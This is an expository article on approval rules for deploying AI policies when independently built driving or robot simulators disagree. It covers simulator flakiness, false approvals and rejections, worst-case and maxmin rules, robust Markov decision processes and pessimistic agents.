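# Decision rules for approving an AI policy when independently built simulators disagree

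## The approval decision and its two errors

An approval rule is a procedure for deciding whether an AI system may begin to act in the real world when several simulators have tested it and their results conflict. The decision applies to the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. A self-driving car's policy turns camera images into steering commands, and a robot arm's policy turns images and an instruction into movements. A simulator is a program that predicts what happens when the policy acts. Engineers write some simulators by hand, using equations of motion and models of sensors, and train others, called world models, on recorded data. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model as a model of how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions, and lists ranking and rejecting candidate policies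 among its uses.

Simulation has this role because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that an automated car kills no more people than human drivers do. A change to the software can require new evidence. Testing robot arms is safer but still labour-intensive. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 human hours for 2,500 real trials, and adds that a physical robot never returns to exactly the same starting state.

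### One road in three simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested one lane-keeping model on the same virtual road in three driving simulators, Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. The road was 70 metres long and bent right, then left, then gently right. The model had to keep the car in the right-hand lane until the end. It succeeded in Udacity, but the car left the lane in Donkey and BeamNG. The set-up itself worked, since the study's driving models had all finished 16 gentler roads in all three simulators, ten times each.

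Getting from these drives to a decision takes four steps. First, every simulator starts the policy from the same conditions. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with two of the same simulators, placed the car at the centre of the right lane at the start of each road and gave the simulators the same asphalt, lane markings and grass. Second, each simulator returns a score, which here is the largest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane during the drive. Third, a criterion turns the score into a verdict. Sorokin and colleagues count a deviation of more than 2.2 metres as a failure, so the verdicts on the 70-metre road are pass, fail, fail. Fourth, an approval rule takes the verdicts of the whole panel and returns approve, reject or investigate.

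In symbols, if s_i is the score of the policy in simulator i, then

v_i = pass if s_i ≤ 2.2, and fail otherwise,

decision = R(v_1, v_2, ..., v_n).

Engineers can argue about the first three steps on technical grounds, but choosing R requires a judgment about how much a mistake in each direction matters. Without that judgment, a result of pass, fail, fail is compatible with any of the three answers.

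One road is too little to judge a driver by, so the score usually summarises many runs. Biagiola and colleagues drove two versions of a steering network called Dave-2 over 25 random roads in one simulator. One version finished 21 of them and the other 24. Only the second version meets a criterion of 90 per cent, but both meet a criterion of 80 per cent. World models for robots produce a score in a similar way. In Ma and colleagues' procedure, the world model starts from the first frame of a real recording. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frames, and the policy reacts to those, until the task ends. A person or a second AI model then judges from the generated video whether the task succeeded. The simulated score is the share of runs that succeed, and the real score is the same share on a physical robot. From here on, a policy is acceptable if its real score would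 meet the criterion.

### What "independently built" means

Strictly, "independently built" simulators would come from different teams and share no code, training data or model of physics. Actual panels only partly meet this standard. Udacity comes from an online-education company and Donkey from an open-source project for self-driving model cars, but both run on the Unity 3D game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. BeamNG treats it as a mesh of mass points connected by springs, so the body can deform. A panel of these three simulators is therefore closer to having two independent models of physics than three.

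The researchers further linked the three simulators by giving them the same scenery. The comparison needed this, but it means that any unrealistic feature of the scenery appears in all three. They also trained the driving models on images from all three simulators, so the policy was later tested in environments it had already seen in training.

Many world models start from the same few openly available video generators, such as Wan and Cosmos, which each team then trains further on robot recordings. If two laboratories both start from Wan, their training differs only in this later part. Teams can also use the same judge to evaluate the videos. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), for example, used the language model GPT-5 to decide whether a generated video showed a success. A second team using GPT-5 this way would be subject to the same misreadings, even if its world model had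 nothing in common with the first.

Simulators can be built more or less independently. Building them separately makes it more plausible that their errors are statistically independent but does not guarantee it, because two teams that have never met can still make the same simplification about tyre grip.

### Why use more than one

When a policy fails a test in a single simulator, we can't tell from that test alone whether the fault lies in the policy or the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran one pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. They pointed out that a fault found this way may lie in the simulator or its sensor models, and recommended testing in several simulators. Biagiola and colleagues recommend the same because agreement among simulators raises confidence that the behaviour will recur elsewhere, and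 because using several protects against having picked the worst one.

Their results support the second reason better than the first. They checked how closely failure rates in BeamNG and Udacity followed those in a digital twin, a software replica of a particular vehicle, here a 1:16 scale electric car. For one version of Dave-2, the correlation was 0.65 with BeamNG alone, 0.58 with Udacity alone and 0.71 with the two combined. Across six pairings of network and image type, the combination did best in four, fell between the two simulators in one and did worse than either in one. So a panel does not always beat the best simulator in it. But the researchers could tell which simulator was best only because they had the twin to compare with, and most users of general-purpose simulators lack one.

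A single common simulator, which every developer has to use, makes results comparable but lacks this protection. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a test of six robot policies on the same 90 sessions each, in which the simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. Even a biased simulator may rank policies correctly if it overestimates their performance by similar amounts. But the same bias makes some unacceptable policies appear to meet a fixed approval criterion.

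### False approval and false rejection

A false approval means approving a policy that would be unacceptable in the real world, and a false rejection means rejecting one that would be acceptable. Lambertenghi and colleagues trace these errors to opposite faults in simulators. A simulator more benign than reality creates "false confidence" because real failures do not show up in it, while one that produces failures with no real counterpart creates "false alarms".

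Both errors occur in practice. *DreamTrue* (2026), a study of world models for two-armed robots, found that existing models generated videos of completed tasks where the robot's grasp had in fact failed. The models overstated success most for weak policies, which an approval rule is meant to stop. In the study's linear fit to these models' results, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent would score about 18 per cent, while one with a true rate of 90 per cent would score about 91. The true rates came from a conventional simulator rather than a physical robot. The opposite error appears in the lane-keeping work. On a set of roads with three curves, Dave-2 never failed in BeamNG or the digital twin, but it did fail in Udacity. An approver using only Udacity would have counted those failures against Dave-2.

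The errors also differ in how easily they are discovered. Once a policy is in use, accidents or complaints may reveal a false approval. A false rejection usually stays hidden because the policy is never used, so nobody learns that it would have done well.

A simulator's verdict can be wrong without making the final decision wrong. A wrong pass, where a simulator passes an unacceptable policy, leads to a false approval only if the rule approves the policy. A wrong fail, where a simulator fails an acceptable policy, leads to a false rejection only if the rule rejects it. With a single simulator, a wrong verdict is also a wrong decision, but with a larger panel the rule determines how many wrong verdicts it takes to produce one.

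Validating a simulator involves a similar pair of errors. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015) call the probability of rejecting a valid simulation model the "model builder's risk" and the probability of accepting an invalid one the "model user's risk". These risks concern whether to trust the simulator at all, and a simulator correctly accepted as valid can still be wrong about a particular policy.

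### Combining verdicts and combining scores

An approval rule can count the simulators' verdicts, or it can combine their scores and apply the criterion once to the result. The two procedures can lead to opposite decisions on the same drives. Suppose the three simulators return deviations of 0.4, 2.3 and 2.4 metres. Two of the three fail the 2.2-metre criterion, but the average is 1.7 metres, which passes. With deviations of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0 metres, two of the three pass, but the average is about 2.4 metres, which fails.

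Pass/fail verdicts discard the margin, so a car that strays 2.3 metres counts the same as one that leaves the road entirely. Scores keep the margin, but they are comparable only if a metre of deviation means the same thing in every simulator. They can also mislead at the extremes. Sorokin and colleagues stopped each drive once the deviation exceeded 3 metres, so their scores barely distinguish a slow drift from a complete loss of control, and any average depends partly on the cut-off. Neither verdicts nor scores record why a policy failed, so two simulators can agree that a policy fails while producing quite different failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared world models on five robot policies and found that the model whose success rates correlated best with the reference, at 0.597, had a correlation of only 0.348 on failures of execution.

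Biagiola and colleagues multiplied the simulators' failure probabilities, so a road on which the car always fails in one simulator and never in the other gets 1 × 0 = 0. For deviation from the lane centre, they rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1 and took the smaller one. They call this conservative, and it is for their purpose, because they wanted to report only failures likely to be real so that engineers would not waste scarce field tests. Sorokin and colleagues likewise count a failure only if it occurs in every simulator. Using that rule for approval would be very lenient, because a policy would need to pass in only one simulator. The lane-keeping model that left its lane in two simulators out of three would be approved.

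### A running example

Take a panel of three simulators, A, B and C, with the same error rates:

P(pass | policy unacceptable) = 0.10

P(fail | policy acceptable) = 0.15

On average, each simulator wrongly passes 10 of every 100 unacceptable policies and wrongly fails 15 of every 100 acceptable ones. We first assume that the errors are also independent for policies of the same kind. If a policy is unacceptable, a wrong pass from A does not change the chance of a wrong pass from B, and the same holds for wrong fails on acceptable policies. Over a mixed batch, the verdicts of A and B will still tend to agree, because both simulators pass most acceptable policies and fail most unacceptable ones.

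How far a pass can be trusted depends on the share of submitted policies that are unacceptable, as well as on the two error rates. If 200 of 1,000 policies are unacceptable, simulator A passes 20 of those and 680 of the 800 acceptable ones, so about 3 per cent of its passes are wrong. If 500 are unacceptable, between 10 and 11 per cent of the same simulator's passes are wrong.

The rates of 0.10 and 0.15 are invented, and real simulators vary widely. *MiraBench* (2026) altered robot tasks so that they should fail, then counted how often world models generated a success anyway. The rates for three models were 60.0, 37.9 and 0.0 per cent, on about 30 clips each. These are errors on single clips, while a verdict on a whole policy rests on many runs, but the spread gives no reason to assume that the simulators on a panel are equally accurate.

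The error rates can only be measured against real outcomes, which are scarce for new AI policies. The comparison that produced the correlation of 0.983 covered six policies. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) covered three, with five real runs per task for each, and both of its world models made the tasks easier than they were in reality. These samples are far too small. If a simulator correctly fails six out of six unacceptable policies, its true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent requires testing 29 unacceptable policies with no wrong passes, and real trials are needed to establish that all 29 are unacceptable.

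## Why independently built simulators disagree

In the running example, each simulator judges at least 85 per cent of policies correctly, yet split verdicts are common. The chance that A, B and C do not all agree is

1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³ ≈ 0.38 for an acceptable policy,

1 − 0.90³ − 0.10³ = 0.27 for an unacceptable one.

If 200 of 1,000 submitted policies are unacceptable, the panel splits on about 360. The example treats the errors behind these splits as chance events, but actual disagreements have causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Rerunning a test can settle a split that comes from randomness, but not one that comes from two teams modelling tyre grip differently.

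### Randomness inside one simulator

A simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with nothing changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for such tests in five set-ups, which paired various driving systems with BeamNG or CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. In another, the car drove normally on one run, but on a later run it veered off the road for no apparent reason, entered a car park and crashed into a building.

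Amini and colleagues define two kinds of flakiness. If f_1, ..., f_n are the scores from n runs of the same test, then

soft flakiness = max(f_1, ..., f_n) − min(f_1, ..., f_n),

and the test is hard flaky if at least one run scores above the pass threshold and at least one scores at or below it. Soft flakiness changes the score, and hard flakiness changes the verdict. Depending on the set-up, 4 to 68 per cent of tests showed notable variation in their scores, and the rate of hard flakiness ranged from 1 to 74 per cent. A set-up that checked only lane-keeping had the lowest rate, which is some reassurance about the lane-keeping comparisons described earlier.

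In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 five-minute (approximately) CARLA scenarios ten times each. They froze the driving model so that any variation would come from the simulator. Results varied in 31.3 per cent of the scenarios, while a separate experiment in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, found no variation. In one CARLA scenario, the car met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it crossed safely, it collided, or the two cars blocked each other.

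Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario towards the 31.3 per cent if the number of violations of any kind differed between runs, so the figure is not a rate of changed verdicts. A car that ran one red light on some runs and two on others would count, even though it should fail every time. Ten runs can also miss flakiness, because a test that fails one time in ten still has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of passing all ten.

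Some of the randomness is deliberate. A programmer may have a virtual pedestrian choose randomly among several behaviours, and can make the choice repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Unintended randomness is harder to remove. Its causes include physics calculations, image rendering and running several processes at once, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

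The policy can also cause simulator results to differ. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2024), Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues simulated the same race car lap 30 times and got varying results even with artificial sensor noise switched off. Part of the variation came from the timing of the simulator's separate programs, and part from a mathematical solver inside the car's controller. The solver is part of the policy, so its randomness would also affect results in every other simulator and on the track.

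### One scenario, two translations

Before two simulators can run the same test, someone has to rebuild it in each of them, and much can change in the process. Borg and colleagues showed this early on when they moved PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, from the simulator PreScan to its competitor Pro-SiVIC. The move took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit. They kept the scene as plain as possible, with a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right, and removed buildings and shadows, but differences remained. PreScan's default pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. In Pro-SiVIC, mountains hid the horizon and the road had a dirt shoulder. The software that received Pro-SiVIC's data also missed a fifth of the messages, so the researchers ran each scenario 20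 times and used the most frequent result.

A search program then varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. The researchers called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. By this measure, 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios were unsafe. These totals are similar, but the simulators agreed less closely when the researchers ran each set in the other simulator.

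| Simulator in which the search found the 400 scenarios | Unsafe in both | Unsafe there, safe in the other | Safe there, unsafe in the other | Safe in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 | 151 | 38 | 133 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 24 | 0 | 164 |

The two simulators' verdicts differed on 189 of the 400 scenarios from PreScan (47 per cent), but on 24 of the 400 from Pro-SiVIC (6 per cent). The same two simulators, testing the same system, can therefore appear to agree almost always or about half the time, depending on which one was used to choose the tests. Neither rate is a good guide to how often they would disagree in ordinary driving, because the search selected scenarios that were dangerous in one of the simulators.

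Of the 151 scenarios that changed from unsafe to safe, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. PeVi only issues warnings and never brakes, so it could not have altered their paths. The difference must come from how the simulators move cars and people, or from how the starting conditions were translated. In the other 45, the danger remained but PeVi detected the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues suggest the sensor models, the pedestrian's movement and PeVi's own code as possible reasons. The only weakness of PeVi found in both simulators was that it did badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

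### Physics, sensors and other road users

The race-car experiment isolates the effect of physics. Sagmeister and colleagues started from a real lap of the Monza circuit in June 2023, on which their driverless car reached 267 km/h. They kept the controller and planned path the same and changed only the mathematical model of the car, running 30 laps with each version. They scored each lap by its largest sideways deviation from the planned path. With the most detailed model, the average score was about 0.1 metres from that of the real lap. Versions with altered tyre models, and one that merged the left and right wheels, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, an error of more than 40 per cent.

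All the versions except one with 10 per cent less tyre grip tended to underestimate the real car's deviations, so an approver who relied on them would lean towards false approval. Near the car's limit, the reduction in grip had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification of the equations. Two teams that use the same equations but estimate grip differently can therefore disagree more than two teams that use different equations.

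Most of the differences between versions also grew as the car cornered harder. Two simulators might therefore agree about a cautious policy and disagree about an aggressive one, so rare disagreement on past policies is only weak evidence that they will agree about a new policy that drives differently. The comparison with reality uses a single real lap, and the detailed model did so well partly because the team had fitted it to recorded data from the car.

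For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies that develop or test automated driving. They report that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing how it perceives its surroundings, because lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. PreScan and Pro-SiVIC differ along these lines because PreScan's makers concentrate on physics and mechanics, while Pro-SiVIC's makers concentrate on sensors.

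Simulators also disagree because other road users behave differently in them. In CARLA, a built-in traffic module controls the surrounding cars and pedestrians, including the red car at the four-way stop. Another simulator would have its own rules for when such a car gives way, so a policy that edges into junctions could pass where other cars yield readily and crash where they do not. Testers also may not know how much traffic a test contained, because CARLA does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it succeeded in placing in the scene, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025).

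### Different criteria for failure

Two simulators can produce similar drives and still return different verdicts if their operators define failure differently. In the searches by Borg and colleagues, PreScan had more failures than Pro-SiVIC if a collision counts as failure (396 of 400 scenarios against 345 of 400), but slightly fewer if a missed pedestrian does (229 against 236). The definition also affects how random the verdicts look. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1 and 5 per cent of its tests were flaky, depending on how a failing test was defined.

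With world models, the success criterion also depends on the judge that scores the generated video. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, and first checked it on 48 recordings of real robots that people had already labelled as successes or failures. It matched the labels on 42 and mistook the other six, a quarter of the 24 failures, for successes. A laboratory with a stricter judge would report lower success rates from the same videos.

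### Finding the cause

Repeated runs come first, because without them a difference between simulators cannot be distinguished from a difference between runs. Suppose a policy passes a test with probability p in one simulator and q in another. Then

P(two runs in the first simulator differ) = 2p(1 − p),

P(two runs in the second simulator differ) = 2q(1 − q),

P(one run in each simulator differs) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

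Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)², the part of the disagreement that randomness within the simulators does not explain. If p and q are both 0.8, this remainder is zero, but single runs will still differ 32 per cent of the time. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, single runs will differ 56 per cent of the time, with 40 percentage points from randomness and 16 from differences between the simulators. Sorokin and colleagues combine simulators partly because they expect shared results to be less flaky, but a single run in each gives no estimate of p or q.

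The teams also need to summarise their repeated runs in the same way. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when their search ran each test several times and kept the worst score than when it ran each test once. Suppose two teams use identical software to test a policy that passes 90 per cent of its runs. A team that reports a single run will usually report a pass, while a team that reports the worst of ten will report a fail about 65 per cent of the time.

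Repeating tests takes a long time because CARLA tends to run more slowly than real time. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests after one run. The classifiers' F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms, were 82 to 96 per cent in three set-ups. A tester could use such a classifier to choose which tests to repeat.

Checking the criterion takes much less work, because the tester can apply one definition of failure to the logs of both simulators without running anything again. If the verdicts then match, the difference in definitions caused the disagreement. If they still differ, the next step is to align the inputs: the same starting positions, speeds, traffic and planned path, taken from each simulator's output as well as its settings file. Sagmeister and colleagues did this by replaying the path the real car had planned.

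The simulators stay aligned only at the start of a drive. Once the policy steers slightly differently in one simulator, it receives different images there, and the two drives diverge. A tester can remove the policy's reactions by sending the same recorded steering commands to both simulators, so that the test compares only their physics. But Sagmeister and colleagues caution that results from such tests do not carry over to a car that responds to its own errors.

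Exchanging components deals with this problem by keeping the policy in control. If the verdict changes when the tester replaces only the tyre model, the tyre model matters for this policy on this test. The tester needs access to the simulator's parts, and exchanging one part at a time can miss causes that act only in combination. The method also cannot show which tyre model is right. Sagmeister and colleagues could tell which versions were worse only because they could compare them with the real lap. Some disagreements will remain unexplained after all of these checks. One tester told Song and colleagues about occasional critical failures that nobody can reproduce under the same conditions, and none of the interviewees knew of a general solution.

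### From agreement to accuracy

Knowing why two simulators differ does not establish which of them, if either, matches the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed research on that question in automated driving, selecting 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality from 4,195 publications. They divide a test into six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each may be real or simulated in a given experiment, and a tester can also use the list to choose which components to swap.

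Of the 235 studies, 76 per cent try to reduce the gap and 94 per cent report some form of measurement or validation. Only 61, about a quarter, report more than one of four types of measure: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even in those 61, reporting several types of measure does not show that a particular discrepancy changed a verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy, or adding real-world content to a simulator, does not by itself show that simulated and physical verdicts agree.

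The same caution applies to agreement between simulators. Two teams could adjust their tyre models until their results matched, and both models could end up matching real driving less closely than before. Errors shared by all the simulators on a panel produce no disagreement to investigate. Physical tests on small vehicles still leave some doubt because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, results on a scaled-down car do not automatically transfer to a full-size one. This limits what anyone can conclude from the comparison with a 1:16 scale car described earlier.

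### Levels and rankings

Simulators can disagree about how good a policy is while agreeing about which of two policies is better. Where the score is a success rate, write the score of policy π in simulator i as

s_i(π) = r(π) + b_i + d_i(π).

Here r(π) is the real success rate, b_i is simulator i's average error over the policies under comparison, and d_i(π) is the remaining error for policy π. When we subtract one policy's score from another's in the same simulator, b_i cancels, so only the d terms can reverse a ranking. They do so when their difference outweighs the real difference between the policies.

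Suppose the criterion is a success rate of 65 per cent, and simulators A, B and C return these scores for two policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 70 (acceptable) | 60 (unacceptable) |
| Simulator A | 85 (pass) | 75 (pass) |
| Simulator B | 55 (fail) | 45 (fail) |
| Simulator C | 62 (fail) | 68 (pass) |

A and B give opposite verdicts on both policies, but both correctly rank X above Y. They disagree about the predicted outcome levels. C's errors average to zero, so it would look like the best of the three in a check of average error, but it is wrong about both policies and ranks Y above X.

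Scardecchia and Yang observed a reversal of this kind in world models. They ran three robot policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, in five world models on 17 tasks, with ten starting images per task. One team built all five world models from the same robot recordings, so the test is more like swapping components in one simulator than comparing independent simulators. The world models differed in how they compressed images. Three used compression that was good at reproducing individual images. The other two used compression that the researchers had also trained on how one frame leads to the next.

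A world model of this type turns random noise into video frames in a series of steps. Using fewer steps saves computation. With ten steps, the correlation between simulated and real success rates, across all combinations of policy and task, ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 for the five models. With two steps, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for the three models trained only on individual images, while the other two reached 0.51 and 0.67. In the three models with low correlations, Octo ranked above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA had done better on the real robot.

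The researchers then looked at each policy separately and found that reducing the number of steps changed the correlation across tasks by at most 0.14. The three models could still distinguish easier tasks from harder ones about as well as before, but they became worse at comparing policies. A validation study that used only one policy would have missed this decline. The result comes from only three policies and one training run of each world model, so it shows that a ranking can reverse but not how often.

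Approving a policy against a fixed criterion depends on the level of its score, while choosing between two developers' policies depends on their ranking. Errors in level are easier to correct than errors in ranking. If a few policies have known real scores, a tester can estimate b_i from them and subtract it. A tester can also use a straight line to correct an error that shrinks steadily as policies improve, like the one in *DreamTrue*. Neither correction removes d_i(π), which a tester can measure only for policies that have already had real trials. A policy awaiting approval usually hasn't had any.

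## The worst-case rule: every simulator must approve

An approver who has no real trials of a policy, and so cannot tell which simulator is right about it, can insist that all of them pass it. This is the worst-case rule. For verdicts,

approve if v_1, v_2, ..., v_n are all passes.

For scores where higher is better, such as success rates, and a criterion c,

approve if min(s_1, ..., s_n) ≥ c.

When lower values are better, as with deviation from the lane centre, the largest value must stay within the limit. The rule rejects the lane-keeping model from the 70-metre road because it passed in only one of three simulators. If every simulator uses the same criterion, the two versions of the rule always give the same decision, because the lowest score reaches c only when all the scores do. A majority vote and an average, by contrast, can conflict, as shown earlier.

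### False rejections grow with the panel

An unacceptable policy gets through only if every simulator wrongly passes it, while an acceptable one needs every simulator to be right. With the error rates of the running example and independent errors,

P(approve | policy unacceptable) = 0.10ⁿ,

P(reject | policy acceptable) = 1 − 0.85ⁿ.

The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 submitted policies, 200 of them unacceptable.

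| Simulators | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Unacceptable policies approved | Acceptable policies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.278 | 2 | 222 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.2 | 309 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.556 | 0.002 | 445 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.803 | almost 0 | 643 |

Each added simulator prevents fewer false approvals than the one before. The second prevents 18 and causes 102 more false rejections, or about six for each false approval prevented. The third prevents 1.8 and causes 87, or 48 for each. A fourth would cause more than 400 for each. Whether it is worth rejecting 48 acceptable policies to stop one unacceptable policy depends on how bad each mistake is. With three simulators, about 61 per cent of the rejected policies are acceptable, so a rejection is weak evidence that a policy is unacceptable.

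These figures assume that the simulators' errors are independent. If the simulators all made the same mistakes, the false approval rate would stay at 0.10 however many there were. Whether or not errors are independent, the rule's false approval rate is no higher than the lowest rate among the individual simulators, and its false rejection rate is no lower than the highest rate among them.

An approver can slow the growth in false rejections as simulators are added by relaxing the criterion each one applies. For a panel of three to reject only 15 per cent of acceptable policies, each simulator can wrongly fail at most about 5.3 per cent of them. On a panel of ten, the limit is 1.6 per cent. A relaxed criterion lets each simulator pass more unacceptable policies, but the panel approves only those that every simulator passes. Three independent simulators that each wrongly passed 46 per cent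 of unacceptable policies would together approve fewer than 10 per cent of them. Requiring every simulator to pass a policy is therefore not always stricter than using one simulator with a demanding criterion.

### False rejections also grow with the number of scenarios

The same multiplication happens inside a simulator if one failed scenario is enough to fail the policy. Take a sound policy, 100 scenarios and three simulators, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a spurious failure on each run. The chance of at least one spurious failure is

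1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

It would be under 10 per cent with one simulator, and 95 per cent with 1,000 scenarios in three simulators. A rate of 0.1 per cent is not unusually high. In the least flaky set-up that Amini and colleagues examined, 1 per cent of tests had verdicts that changed between runs. If each of those tests failed spuriously on one run in ten, the average spurious failure rate over all tests would be 0.1 per cent.

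One remedy is to let the policy fail one scenario in each simulator. This cuts spurious rejections from 26 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, but it also admits a policy with a real, repeatable fault in one of the 100 scenarios. Another is to rerun every failed scenario and count only those that fail again, which cuts spurious rejections to 0.03 per cent if the failures are random. However, a real fault that appears on half of all runs is then counted only a quarter of the time.

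### Maxmin and robust decision theory

Decision theorists reached a similar rule by studying choices under unknown probabilities. Imagine one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red is unlikely there, black is likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe a person who has a set C of probability distributions in mind and values an option f at its lowest expected utility,

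V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The person then picks the option with the highest value, which gives maxmin its name. Minimax regret, a different rule, compares options by how far they fall short of the best one available. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences take the maxmin form exactly when they satisfy a list of axioms. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. The set C describes the person's preferences, so the theorem neither requires the true distribution to lie in C nor guarantees anything about how the choices turn out.

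Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish two standards for a choice. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, which in their model requires it to be at least as good as the alternative under every distribution in the set. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong, a standard they model with maxmin. An approval under the worst-case rule meets the objective standard, since anyone who accepts the panel and the criterion has to accept the result. A rejection after a split meets only the subjective standard, because it depends on the approver's caution, and a bolder approver could defend approval using the same verdicts.

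A policy acts many times, and robust Markov decision processes extend maxmin to that case. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a known probability and earns a reward. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy π under transition probabilities P by

R(π, P) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...],

where r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In the robust version, the decision maker knows only that P lies in some set, and the policy's score is the lowest R(π, P) over that set. If the true P is in the set, the policy's real expected return is at least this high. Each simulator on a panel supplies one candidate for P.

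The worst-case rule can reject a policy that might be perfect in the real world, as an example in Grand-Clément's notes shows. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action has these probabilities reversed. Suppose one simulator sets p at 0 and another sets it at 1. A policy that always takes the same action never reaches the good state in one of the simulators, so its worst-case score is zero. A policy that chooses by coin toss reaches the good state half the time in both, so it is the one selected under the rule.

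Finding a policy's lowest score on a panel only requires running the policy in each simulator. Finding its lowest score over a general set of possible worlds is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), so in practice no known method stays fast as problems grow. Researchers often simplify the task by assuming rectangularity, which means that an imaginary adversary may choose the worst probabilities separately for each state, or for each state and action. Ou and Bi (2024) write in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that such assumptions make the problem tractable but have a reputation for being conservative.

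An approver can become more conservative in the same way without noticing. Suppose simulator A gives a policy a success rate of 95 per cent in cities and 75 per cent on motorways, while B gives it 75 and 95. With equal weight on both kinds of road, the policy averages 85 per cent in each simulator and meets a criterion of 80. If the approver takes the lower figure for each kind of road before averaging, the policy scores 75 and fails. Taking the lower figures first guards against a combination that neither team built, B's cities with A's motorways. That combination may still be the accurate one, if A is wrong about cities and B is wrong about motorways.

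### Pessimism over a set of world models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that robust methods of this kind assume roughly accurate transition probabilities everywhere, which would require observing the failures that a cautious policy is supposed to avoid. Their own theoretical agent starts with a list of world models and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At every step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a level β, then follows the policy whose lowest expected return among those models is highest. For example, if four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03 and β is 0.95, the agent keeps the first three and ignores the fourth.

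Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. They also prove that, for a high enough β, the agent itself is very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before. These results assume that the agent's list of world models includes the true one. Listing every world model that a computer could in principle approximate makes this assumption mild, but then nobody could run the agent.

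Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this kind of pessimism into a bound on the probability of harm. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority can outvote that member, whereas the highest estimate of harm on the committee is never below the correct one. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the researchers rank them by probability given the data. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then

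P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among those kept.

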